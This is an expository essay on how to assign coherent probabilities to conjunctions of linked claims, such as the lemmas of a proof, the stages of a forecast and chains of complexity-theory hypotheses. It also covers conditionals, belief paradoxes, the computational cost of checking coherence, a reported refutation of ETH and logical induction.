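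With more than two claims, it is easier to work with uncertainty, which is 1 minus probability. A conjunction is false only if at least one of its parts is false, so its uncertainty is at most the sum of its parts' uncertainties. Lemmas 8, 9 and 10 have uncertainties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, so their conjunction has an uncertainty of at most 0.25 and a probability of at least 0.75. A conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part, so the probability here is at most 0.90.

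The probability that all three lemmas are true depends on how their errors overlap. If at most one lemma can be false, the chances of failure add up to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the probability is 0.75. If lemmas 9 and 10 always fail together, and lemma 8 fails only when they do, it is 0.90. If the lemmas are independent, it is the product, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695.

Conditional probabilities fix the exact value, because for any three claims

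P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose the author gives lemma 8 a probability of 0.95, lemma 9 a probability of 0.94 if lemma 8 is true, and lemma 10 a probability of 0.96 if both are true. The conjunction has probability 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. This calculation doesn't assume independence, but the author has to judge the two conditional probabilities separately, because they can't be derived from the probabilities of the individual lemmas.

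### Checking more of the proof

If the checker confirms lemma 9 and the author still gives lemmas 8 and 10 credences of 0.95 and 0.90, the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.90, and the product rises to 0.855.

But the author should keep those two credences only if lemma 9 is independent of the others. In general, after learning that lemma 9 is true, the author should divide the old probability of the conjunction by 0.90, the old credence in lemma 9. If the old probability was 0.75, the new one is 0.83. If it was 0.90, the new one is 1, because the proof could fail only if lemma 9 was false, and the check has ruled that out. The same successful check can therefore raise the author's credence in the proof a little or a lot, depending on what the lemmas' possible errors have in common.

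Proof checkers have bugs too, so assume for illustration that each of the eight checked lemmas gets a probability of 0.999 instead of 1. Whoever translated the informal lemmas into the checker's language may also have got a definition wrong, in which case the program has proved a different statement from the one intended. No checker can rule this out, so assume a credence of 0.97 that the formal statements match the informal ones. The table adds these changes one at a time.

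| State of the proof | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven lemmas checked | 0.750 | 0.770 | 0.900 |
| Eight checked, other credences unchanged | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Each checked lemma lowered to 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Match with the informal statements at 0.97 | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.900 |

The checker's errors are probably not independent, since one bug in its core could make it wrongly accept all eight lemmas. If the eight checks are either all right or all wrong, the doubt of 0.001 counts once instead of eight times, and the lowest value in the third row becomes 0.849. With these numbers, the doubt about translation lowers the probability more than all the doubts about the checker combined.

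The bounds are much wider for long chains. If each of 100 steps has a credence of 0.99, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the probability that every step is correct can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. If the steps are independent, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The same product holds however the errors are connected if 0.99 is the probability that each step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. To guarantee a probability of 0.9 for the whole chain without knowing anything about dependence, each step would need a credence of 0.999. Few informal arguments come close to that, which is one reason to use statistical filters that delete doubtful steps.

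### From premises to conclusion

Adding up the lemmas' uncertainties applies a rule associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams, which says that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. An argument is valid if there is no world where its premises are all true and its conclusion is false, so in every world where the conclusion is false, some premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the probability that some premise is false, which is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966.

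Edgington shows why it matters whether an argument is valid. Suppose you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. You must then be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. If the three are playing tennis instead, the same credences in "Mary beats John" and "John beats Sue" allow any credence in "Mary beats Sue", because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

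A system that breaks Adams's rule is open to a Dutch book. Suppose it accepts that the three unchecked lemmas imply the theorem (taking the other seven as certain), but gives the theorem a probability of only 0.70. An opponent buys a ticket from the system for $0.70 that pays $1 if the theorem is true, and sells the system similar tickets on the three lemmas for a total of $2.75. The opponent is now $2.05 ahead. If all three lemmas are true, the opponent pays $3 and collects $1 on the theorem, for a net payment of $2. Otherwise at most two lemma tickets win, so the opponent pays at most $2. In either case the opponent keeps at least $0.05.

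If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some probability distribution makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If the argument has spare premises, the sum overstates how uncertain the conclusion can be. Adams's refinement divides each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest group of premises that includes it and whose removal would break the argument. Premises that the argument never needs contribute nothing to the total. Suppose lemmas 9 and 10 are alternative ways of filling the same gap, so that the proof needs lemma 8 and either 9 or 10. The uncertainties of 9 and 10 are then halved, and the total falls from 0.25 to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15.

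Dragonevskiy extends the rule to systems that are only nearly coherent. Suppose each step of a derivation uses at most m side premises, each with an uncertainty of at most ε, and the system exceeds Adams's limit by at most δ at each step. After n steps, the conclusion's uncertainty exceeds that of the starting claim by at most n(mε + δ). With one side premise per step, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.001, a hundred steps can add up to 0.2. Dragonevskiy also argues that overconfidence in a derived claim is open to a Dutch book. This is true where the constraints set an upper limit on the claim's probability, as they do for "every step is correct", but Adams's rule sets no upper limit on the probability of the conclusion itself. A mathematician may coherently give a theorem a probability of 0.99 and a particular proof of it 0.5, since there may be other reasons to believe the theorem.

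### Probabilistic entailment

Adams's rule gives only the lower limit, and it needs exact probabilities for the premises. The logician Theodore Hailperin and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson removed both restrictions with linear programming. In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) calls the problem probabilistic entailment. One lists the worlds, gives each an unknown probability, and writes every known credence as a sum of these unknowns. A linear program then finds the lowest and highest possible probabilities of the target claim.

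Take snow (A) and the late bus (B) again, but suppose that the system gives only two credences, 0.6 to A and 0.8 to "not A or B". Call the probabilities of the four worlds w₁ (snow, late), w₂ (snow, on time), w₃ (no snow, late) and w₄ (no snow, on time). The credences require

w₁ + w₂ = 0.6, w₁ + w₃ + w₄ = 0.8 and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1.

So w₂ is 0.2, w₁ is 0.4, and w₃ and w₄ share the remaining 0.4 in some proportion. The probability of a late bus is w₁ + w₃, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Nilsson gives the general form:

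P(A) + P(not A or B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(not A or B).

A further credence can only narrow the interval or expose a contradiction. If the system also gives 0.7 to "snow or a late bus", then w₄ is 0.3, w₃ is 0.1, and the probability of a late bus is exactly 0.5. The same method works when credences are given as ranges, with inequalities in place of equations. If P(A) lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and P(not A or B) between 0.8 and 0.9, then P(B) lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Hailperin and Nilsson's limits are the tightest possible because some coherent distribution reaches each of them.

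The number of worlds again makes this difficult, since twelve unlinked claims need 4,096 unknowns and forty need about a trillion. In 1986, Nilsson thought a dozen claims impractical and suggested splitting large problems into smaller ones joined by a few intermediate claims. This gives only an approximate answer, because the intermediate claims' probabilities may not carry all the relevant information.

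### Choosing one number inside the interval

People often want a single number anyway, and multiplying is the easiest way to get one, but it gives the wrong answer for some linked claims. In the bus example, A has probability 0.6 and "not A or B" has 0.8, so treating them as independent gives 0.48 for their conjunction. But the two claims can never both be false, so the probability that both are true is exactly 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. The correct product is P(A) × P(B given A), or 0.6 × 0.67. A system makes the independence mistake when it estimates a reasoning step by multiplying its credence in the premise by its credence in "the premise is false or the conclusion is true".

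Maximum entropy is a more general method. It chooses the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, which adds as little information as possible to the known credences. Given only the credences in the three unchecked lemmas, it treats them as independent and returns 0.7695 again. For the bus, it splits the free 0.4 equally between w₃ and w₄, which puts the probability of a late bus at 0.6. Nilsson found that it always gives the midpoint of the bounds in problems of this form. This midpoint is not neutral, because it depends on how one lists the worlds. If the system distinguishes early buses from buses exactly on time, without any new evidence about buses, three snowless worlds share the 0.4 instead of two, and the probability of a late bus drops to about 0.53.

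An explicit model of dependence takes more thought, but it has the advantage of being easier to criticise. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the author has misunderstood a definition on which lemmas 8, 9 and 10 all rely, and that this would make all three false. If their errors are otherwise independent, and the credences in the individual lemmas stay at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the probability that all three are true is about 0.835. Because the possible misunderstanding makes the errors more likely to occur together, the chance of at least one error is lower than it would be if the errors were fully independent. A colleague who disagrees with the 4% can substitute another figure and recompute.

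The remaining option is to report the interval. Nilsson treats its width as a measure of ignorance. A doctor with good evidence that a treatment works in half of all cases can report 0.5, while a doctor with no evidence should report 0 to 1. An interval is also enough for many decisions. If the interval for the theorem is 0.75 to 0.90, someone who would build on it at any probability above 0.7 can go ahead without asking how the lemmas' errors are related. Someone who needs 0.8 can't decide from the interval alone, and should find out how the errors are related before choosing a number. Multiplying the lemmas' probabilities is reasonable only after looking for common causes of error and finding none.

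### What "if A then B" means

The probability of "if A, then B" depends on whether it is read as "not A or B" or as B given A. "Not A or B" (0.8 in the bus example) is always at least as probable as B given A (0.67), and the gap is (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B given A)). This gap can be large when A is unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) describes someone who thinks the Republicans will lose an election and rejects the idea that they will double income tax if they win. Suppose this person gives a Republican win a probability of 0.1, and a doubled tax given a win a probability of 0.02. "The Republicans don't win or they double the tax" then has probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.902. If conditionals are read as "not A or B", almost every one with an unlikely condition is probable.

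The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the material reading by arguing that such conditionals are true but misleading to say. The encyclopedia's entry replies that the problem also affects what people believe, whether or not they say it. Someone can reasonably reject the tax conditional while thinking a Republican win unlikely. The reading causes little trouble in pure mathematics, because when B certainly follows from A, the probability of the material conditional and the probability of B given A are both 1.

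It would be convenient if "if A then B" expressed some other claim, true in some worlds and false in others, whose probability always equalled P(B given A). David Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, restates and extends his earlier proof that no such claim exists outside trivial cases. Call the supposed claim A→B. By the law of total probability,

P(A→B) = P(A→B given B) × P(B) + P(A→B given not B) × P(not B).

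If P(A→B) always equals P(B given A), the equality also holds for someone who has just learned B. That person's probability for A→B must be the probability of B given both A and B, which is 1. For someone who has learned that B is false, it must be 0. Weighting these two values by the probabilities of B and not-B gives P(A→B) = P(B), so P(B given A) must equal P(B). In the snow and buses example, this would make snow irrelevant to the probability for buses, and 0.67 would have to equal 0.5.

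One objection is that "not B" may not be specific enough to be anyone's total evidence. Lewis answers with a version of the proof that uses only a finite set of mutually exclusive, highly specific pieces of evidence, and another for people who never become completely certain of what they learn. He grants that one can still avoid the proofs' conclusion by denying their assumption that A→B means the same thing whatever the believer's credences are.

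The coherence-based theory of conditionals drops the assumption that a conditional is always true or false. Gilio, Over and colleagues (2024), in *On trivalent logics, probabilistic weak deduction theorems, and a general import-export principle*, follow de Finetti in treating a conditional as a bet that may be called off. You pay x, and receive 1 if A and B are both true, 0 if A is true and B false, and your x back if A is false. The fair price x is P(B given A), the believer's own conditional credence. The conditional therefore has the value 1, 0 or P(B given A) in those three cases.

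The theory also covers conjunctions of conditionals. Suppose each of two fair coins has an independent 50% chance of being tossed, and a ticket is sold on "if the first coin is tossed, it lands heads, and if the second is tossed, it lands heads". The ticket pays 1 if both coins are tossed and land heads, and 0 if either lands tails. If only one is tossed and it lands heads, the ticket pays 0.5, the price of the remaining conditional. If neither is tossed, the buyer gets the money back. The fair price is 0.25. Reading both conditionals as "not tossed or heads" would give 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Gilio and colleagues also show that the price of such a conjunction lies within the Fréchet bounds calculated from the conditional probabilities. If two conditionals have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the price of their conjunction is therefore between 0.85 and 0.90.

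Lewis's result doesn't apply to this theory, as Castronovo and Sanfilippo (2024) explain in *A probabilistic analysis of selected notions of iterated conditioning under coherence*. Lewis's proof relies on "if B, then if A then B" being equivalent to "if A and B, then B". This kind of equivalence, called import-export, fails in the coherence-based theory. Rejecting it is counterintuitive because the two forms sound interchangeable in ordinary speech, but doing so lets the theory preserve the rules of probability. Castronovo and Sanfilippo found that three older accounts, which keep import-export and allow conditionals only the values true, false and void, violate the rule that P(A and B) = P(B given A) × P(A) when A and B are themselves conditionals.

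### Believing the parts and not the whole

A person can have high credence in every part of a conjunction and low credence in the whole. This is awkward for anyone who sorts claims into believed and not believed. If the person who wrote the ten lemmas treats them as independent and believes any claim with a credence of at least 0.9, that person believes each lemma but does not believe that all ten are true.

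Two paradoxes challenge the principle that a rational person who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". In Edgington's version of the lottery paradox, a million tickets are on sale and one will win. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, yet "every ticket will lose" is false. *Beliefs and Probabilities* (Clermont, 2023) recounts David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in their book but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain.

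The lottery is a stronger case than the preface. Exactly one ticket wins, so no two claims that a ticket will lose can both be false, and the probability that every ticket loses is 0, the Fréchet lower bound. For a book, the credences in the individual statements don't determine the credence in their conjunction. Three hundred statements at 0.99 each have a conjunction of about 0.05 if they are independent, but it could be as high as 0.99 if all the errors would come from one source. Authors who say in the preface that their book probably contains an error need some evidence that errors in books are scattered, which most authors have.

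Makinson dropped the principle. Henry Kyburg agreed, and thought it absurd to demand that all our uncertain knowledge fit into "a single fat statement". Hannes Leitgeb objects that giving up the principle creates worse problems for the traditional theory of belief. A compromise is to believe the conjunction unless its probability falls below the threshold for belief, but applying that rule requires the probabilities that plain belief was meant to avoid. Edgington keeps degrees of belief. If two premises each have probability 0.99, a conclusion that follows from them has probability at least 0.98. This rule explains why combining two beliefs usually seems harmless even though combining a million is not.

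Clermont keeps the principle by distinguishing beliefs from probabilities. On his account, a degree of belief measures how fully the evidence has proved a claim, some belief can stay uncommitted, and a conjunction is as well proved as its weakest part. This gives the conjunction of the lemmas a value of 0.90. The rule may be a sensible measure of proof in court, where Clermont mainly wants to use it. But if it is used to set credences, it always gives the Fréchet upper bound, and in the lottery it would assign 0.999999 to a conjunction that is certainly false.

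### Multiplying the stages of a forecast

Forecasters often break a distant outcome into stages, estimate the probability of each stage given the earlier ones, and multiply. If the estimates are right, the product is the probability that every stage happens. But critics argue that the method systematically gives answers that are too low, and some call it the multiple-stage fallacy.

Overlooking correlation between stages can make a forecaster's probability for the whole chain much too low. Suppose a forecaster is torn equally between two views of the world. In one, each of five stages has an independent probability of 0.9, and in the other, 0.3. Each stage then has an overall probability of 0.6, and multiplying the five gives about 0.08, but the correct answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 0.30. Each stage that happens is evidence for the optimistic view, so the conditional probabilities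 should climb from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.89. Few people revise that far when they imagine the early stages happening, because they picture a surprising event without changing the outlook that made it surprising.

If success at one stage makes the next more likely, multiplying the stages' separate probabilities gives too low an answer. The error is in the estimates, which should assume that the earlier stages succeeded, and multiplication carries it into the result. The answer can also be too high. If the stages compete for the same money, for example, success at one makes the next less likely. Positive correlation does seem more common in forecasts, because one person's general outlook affects every stage, but the claim that multi-stage estimates usually come out too low is supported more by this kind of argument than by a record of past forecasts.

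Omitting other routes to the outcome causes a different error, because the product is the probability of only one path. If the five stages together have probability 0.30 and would bring about the outcome, and the outcome has a 10% chance of happening when at least one stage fails, its probability is about 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37. The correction is smaller when the stages are closer to being necessary, and defenders of stage estimates can fairly say that well-chosen stages leave few other paths. For a theorem the correction can be large, since a false lemma doesn't make the theorem false. If the ten-lemma proof has a 0.77 chance of being sound, and the author would still give the theorem a probability of 0.6 on learning that the proof had failed, the theorem's probability is about 0.91. That is higher than any coherent probability for the conjunction of the lemmas.

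People who judge a whole scenario at once tend to err in the opposite direction, because detail makes a story more believable. *Burdensome Details* describes a 1982 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion of Poland is only one of many events that could lead to a suspension. A reader commented on the essay that some forecasters may have judged the probability of a suspension given an invasion, which can coherently be higher than the probability of a suspension alone.

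That explanation doesn't fit another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. They offered people a bet on a sequence appearing somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Given three sequences to choose from, 65% picked green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter one wins whenever the longer one does. The extra green presumably made the longer sequence look more typical of a mostly green die. Language models also make conjunction errors.

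When a forecaster who multiplies stages disagrees with one who judges the whole story, both may have bad reasons for their estimates. *Burdensome Details* recommends asking separately how anyone knows each detail, which reduces the influence of vivid details but doesn't account for correlation. Estimating the outcome both ways at least shows how large the disagreement is. Sometimes logic alone can show a mistake. A forecaster who gives the whole story 0.30 and one of its stages 0.20 has broken a Fréchet bound and has to change at least one of the two numbers, whichever side is right.

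## Coherence under limited computation and unproved mathematics

It is quick to compare the probability of a story with that of one of its stages, but checking that a large set of credences is coherent can take longer than anyone has. For claims in mathematics, no program can supply fully coherent credences. People and machines therefore have to use a weaker standard, and it isn't obvious what that standard should be.

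### The cost of a complete check

Nilsson's linear programs need one unknown for every world, which is about a trillion for forty unlinked claims. Nobody has found a shortcut that always works, and *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) showed why by proving that checking coherence is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if given a short piece of evidence. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without such evidence. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

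A list of worlds with their probabilities can show that a set of credences is coherent. Suppose a system gives credences to forty basic claims and sixty compounds of them. If these hundred credences are coherent, then by a standard fact about linear programs, some distribution over at most 101 worlds produces them all. Anyone who has those worlds and their probabilities can check each credence by adding the probabilities of the worlds where the claim is true.

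The hard part is finding 101 suitable worlds among a trillion. If a system gives credence 1 to every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A or B or not C", its credences are coherent only if some world satisfies all the conditions at once. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved NP-complete. Credences between 0 and 1 can make coherence harder to check. When each condition mentions only two claims, a computer can quickly tell whether all the conditions can be true together, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that checking whether probabilities for such conditions are coherent is NP-complete.

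Coherence also requires logical omniscience, meaning that a claim true in every world must have credence 1, however hard its truth is to see. If arithmetic must hold in every world, every theorem must have credence 1 and every refutable statement credence 0, including those that nobody has proved or refuted yet. No program can assign credences this way. If one could, sorting statements by whether their credence exceeds 0.5 would put all the theorems on one side and all the refutable statements on the other. Logicians have proved that no program can do this sorting, even if it may put statements that are neither provable nor refutable on either side.

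### Checking small groups

Checking only a few credences at a time takes less computation, but it can miss incoherence. Suppose at most one of three runners can win a race, and a system gives each of them a 0.5 chance. Any two of these claims exclude each other, and their credences sum to 1, so every pair passes the check. But all three credences sum to 1.5, which is more than the maximum of 1. An opponent can sell the system a $1 ticket on each runner for a total of $1.50 and pay out at most $1, for an arbitrage profit of at least $0.50, or 1/6 of a dollar per ticket. With a hundred runners at 0.5 each, every pair still passes, and the profit is at least $0.49 per ticket.

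Checking claims in groups of three exposes both mistakes, but checks on groups of any fixed size k can miss others. If k + 1 mutually exclusive claims each have credence 1/k, they pass every check on k claims, even though all k + 1 credences add up to more than 1.

Dragonevskiy arranges such checks as a ladder. On rung k, an opponent may bet on at most k claims at a time, and only on claims linked by some rule of inference. Rung 2 covers a claim and its negation. Rung 3 adds conjunctions and arguments from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The opponent's guaranteed profit never falls from one rung to the next, and at the top it equals the full arbitrage profit. For any fixed rung, the computation needed is polynomial in the number of claims, but the exponent grows with the rung. The table shows what checking every group among 1,000 claims would involve.

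| Claims per group | Groups | Most worlds per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 4 |
| 3 | 166 million | 8 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 16 |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 32 |

Checking only groups of claims linked by a known rule greatly shortens the list. However, these estimates of the computation needed assume that the possible combinations of truth values within each group are already known. Determining whether even one long formula can be true is a satisfiability problem.

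Checking somewhat larger groups of claims may also achieve little. For example, a system might give credence 1 to every equation in a random list, where each equation has the form "x + y + z is odd" or "x + y + z is even", each of the n unknowns is 0 or 1, and there are many times more equations than unknowns. For large n, almost certainly no assignment satisfies much more than half of the equations, so the arbitrage profit is close to 0.5. Yet any group of equations smaller than some fixed fraction of n can be true together, so if n is large enough, an opponent who looks at a thousand equations at a time finds nothing to exploit. The elimination method taught in schools, which adds equations to cancel unknowns, exposes the contradiction quickly, so small-group checks are a poor use of limited computation here.

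### A chain of unproved claims

Satisfiability provides a real example of linked claims that experts had to judge without proof. In 3-SAT, a version of the problem, each condition mentions at most three variables. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* lists improvements from 1.839ⁿ in 1979 to about 1.307ⁿ in 2011 for methods that make random choices. For 100 variables, the 2011 method needs about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every assignment.

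In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which such improvements can't bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. More exactly, there is a constant c above 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), ignoring polynomial factors. Under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the best possible base also approaches 2 as conditions are allowed to mention more variables, so trying every assignment is close to optimal. SETH implies ETH. ETH implies that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, 3-SAT would have a polynomial-time algorithm, which for large n is faster than 2^(cn) for any positive c. A coherent system must therefore give ETH at least as much credence as SETH, and "P ≠ NP" at least as much as ETH.

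Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, thinks it is too sceptical to withhold credences from such claims until someone proves or refutes them. He tends to agree with Scott Aaronson that in another science P ≠ NP would by now count as a law of nature. Ryan Williams of MIT published credences, which Seto reproduces, of 25% for SETH, 70% for ETH and 80% for P ≠ NP. They rise in the right order, since SETH implies ETH and ETH implies P ≠ NP. These two implications leave only four possible combinations of truth values for the three claims.

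| World | Williams's credences | Rescaled after dropping ETH |
|---|---|---|
| SETH, ETH and P ≠ NP all true | 0.25 | 0 |
| SETH false, ETH and P ≠ NP true | 0.45 | 0 |
| SETH and ETH false, P ≠ NP true | 0.10 | 1/3 |
| All three false (P = NP) | 0.20 | 2/3 |

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) gives the running time of both as 2 to a power of order n log log n / √log n, an exponent that grows only slightly more slowly than n. Credence in ETH falls to 0, and so does credence in SETH, because SETH implies ETH. P ≠ NP remains open because refuting a stronger claim doesn't refute a weaker one.

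The credence in P ≠ NP should still change. Someone who held Williams's credences and learned only that ETH is false should drop the first two worlds and rescale the others, which gives P ≠ NP a probability of 0.10 / 0.30, or 1/3. Few complexity theorists would accept such a drastic fall from 80%. Lance Fortnow had objected in *NP is Hard* (2018) that Williams's 20% for P = NP was nearly 20% too high. If someone gives P = NP only 1% and keeps the 70% for ETH, the same calculation gives 0.29 / 0.30, or about 97%, for P ≠ NP. The two sets of credences differ by 19 points on P ≠ NP before the refutation and by 63 points after it, though both are coherent throughout.

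The actual news was also more specific than "ETH is false". How to revise these credences depends on how likely researchers were to first find algorithms that save so little if P = NP, and how likely they were to do so if P ≠ NP, and Williams's three numbers don't determine either probability.

### Results that rested on the hypotheses

Researchers used ETH and SETH to prove hundreds of theorems that say a problem has no algorithm faster than some time bound if the hypothesis is true. These theorems are still true, but only trivially, because the hypotheses are false. Before the refutation, anyone who accepted such a theorem had to give its conclusion at least as much credence as the hypothesis. That lower bound is now 0. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that these results lose their support.

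Whether each hardness claim is then refuted too depends on whether the implication also ran the other way. For some problems, such as finding a large set of points in a network with no two joined, a translation into 3-SAT lets the faster algorithm apply to them as well. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists this problem among those that now have subexponential algorithms, so the claim that it had none is false. But the same paper reports no known translation of this kind for the problems it studies in which the chosen points must form a connected network. Expressing connectedness in a 3-SAT formula takes on the order of n log n variables, which cancels the gain.

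Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, discusses a case where the implication ran only one way. The problem is to decide, given two lists of n strings of 0s and 1s, whether some string in the first list and some string in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and SETH implied that no algorithm could do it in, say, n^1.99. The new satisfiability algorithms are not known to provide a faster one, so the conjecture that none exists is still open. Suppose someone gave SETH a probability of 0.25 and this conjecture 0.40. After learning only that SETH is false, that person should give the conjecture (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. The probability halves, even though nobody has found a faster algorithm, because 0.25 of the original 0.40 came from the possibility that SETH was true.

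Brunner and colleagues propose rebuilding many of the old results on Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability with an exponent of L^0.99, or any other fixed power below 1, where L is the length of the input. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds every such power. The replacement bounds are only slightly weaker, because the older hypothesis typically rules out an exponent of n^0.99, while ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) recovers some bounds from a different assumption. Paturi told AFP, in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that the research built around ETH "would not simply disappear".

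The refutation is also relevant to how much computation coherence requires, since satisfiability is a special case of checking credences, but it doesn't help in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type are no faster than the best older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extends the speedup to every problem in NP. If checking the evidence for a "yes" takes t steps, finding the answer takes 2 to a power of order t log log t / √log t. But for n basic claims and about as many compounds, the evidence is a list of worlds containing around n² truth values, so t is at least that large and the method is slower than writing out a linear program with 2ⁿ unknowns.

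### Credences in what logic has already settled

If ETH is false, then on the strict standard 0 has always been the only coherent credence in it, and Williams's 70% was incoherent. Giving 70% to SETH and 25% to ETH would have been a different kind of mistake, which anyone who knew that SETH implies ETH could have pointed out at once. A theory of logical uncertainty should explain why these reversed numbers are a mistake and the published ones are reasonable.

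In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem with a bet on a remote digit of π. To be coherent, the bettor has to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Ian Hacking (1967) answered in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* that the possibilities that matter are those the person has not ruled out, which may include some that logic excludes. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit has ten possibilities to consider, and a credence of 0.1 in each is reasonable. A person who knows some premises doesn't count as knowing what follows from them until they draw the conclusion. Drawing it changes their credences much as an observation would.

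In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, Haim Gaifman (2004) has a reasoner assign probabilities only to a restricted set of sentences. Those probabilities have to respect only the logical connections among the sentences that limited means of deduction can establish. Adding sentences or proofs may reveal a conflict, and the reasoner then has to revise those probabilities.

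*Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* ties the idea to computation. In its example, a network of n points has a single largest clique, a group whose members are all joined to one another. The clique has size n^0.49, which is about 91 for 10,000 points. The network determines whether point 17 belongs to the clique, so the strict probability is 0 or 1. An observer who can't find the clique might start from 91 / 10,000, or about 0.9%, and raise or lower this as an algorithm makes progress. The essay expresses the hope that in some cases one algorithm is the best possible, so that its intermediate state reflects what any observer with similar computing power can know about the clique. The probability would then depend on the level of computing power rather than on one person's habits.

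Hacking's and Gaifman's accounts both allow Williams's numbers and rule out the reversed ones, as long as the reasoner knows that SETH implies ETH. Neither account specifies how much a reasoner ought to have worked out. Someone who never draws conclusions rules out very few possibilities, and so is hardly ever incoherent.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines good reasoning by whether anyone with limited computation can profit from the reasoner's mistakes. One program proves a few more theorems each day, for ever. The reasoner is another program, which publishes daily prices for a finite number of claims, and these prices are its credences. A trader is a program that computes a rule for each day's purchases and sales, in time polynomial in the day number. The rule may use current and past prices, but a small change in prices must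 cause only a small change in the trades.

Each day, a trader's holdings have a value in each world consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the prices if, across all days and all such worlds, its losses never exceed some fixed amount but its gains have no upper limit. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits them. This differs from the absence of a Dutch book because a trader can exploit the prices without profiting in every world.

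Suppose the theorem-prover has shown that ETH implies P ≠ NP, but one day a ticket on ETH costs $0.80 and one on P ≠ NP only $0.70. A trader can sell the first, buy the second and keep $0.10, because in every remaining world the ticket it bought pays at least as much as the one it sold. If gaps of $0.10 or more kept recurring, the trader's gains would grow without limit. Prices that satisfy the criterion must therefore eventually respect the chain to within $0.10, or any other margin, even if nobody has settled any of the three claims. The criterion thus distinguishes Williams's numbers from the reversed ones, which the strict standard did not.

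Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that some program can produce such prices. Each day, the program takes the first few traders from a list of all traders, limits each one's possible losses to a budget, and merges them into one large trader, with weights small enough to keep the total finite. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If we raise the price of whatever the trader buys and lower the price of whatever it sells, keeping all prices between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The program finds an approximation good enough to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ, which adds up to at most 1 over all days. If any single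 trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too, so no trader can.

The price of every claim converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 as the list goes on, even when the proofs are so long that the theorem-prover reaches them much later. If no fast program can find a pattern in the remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1. Claims that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

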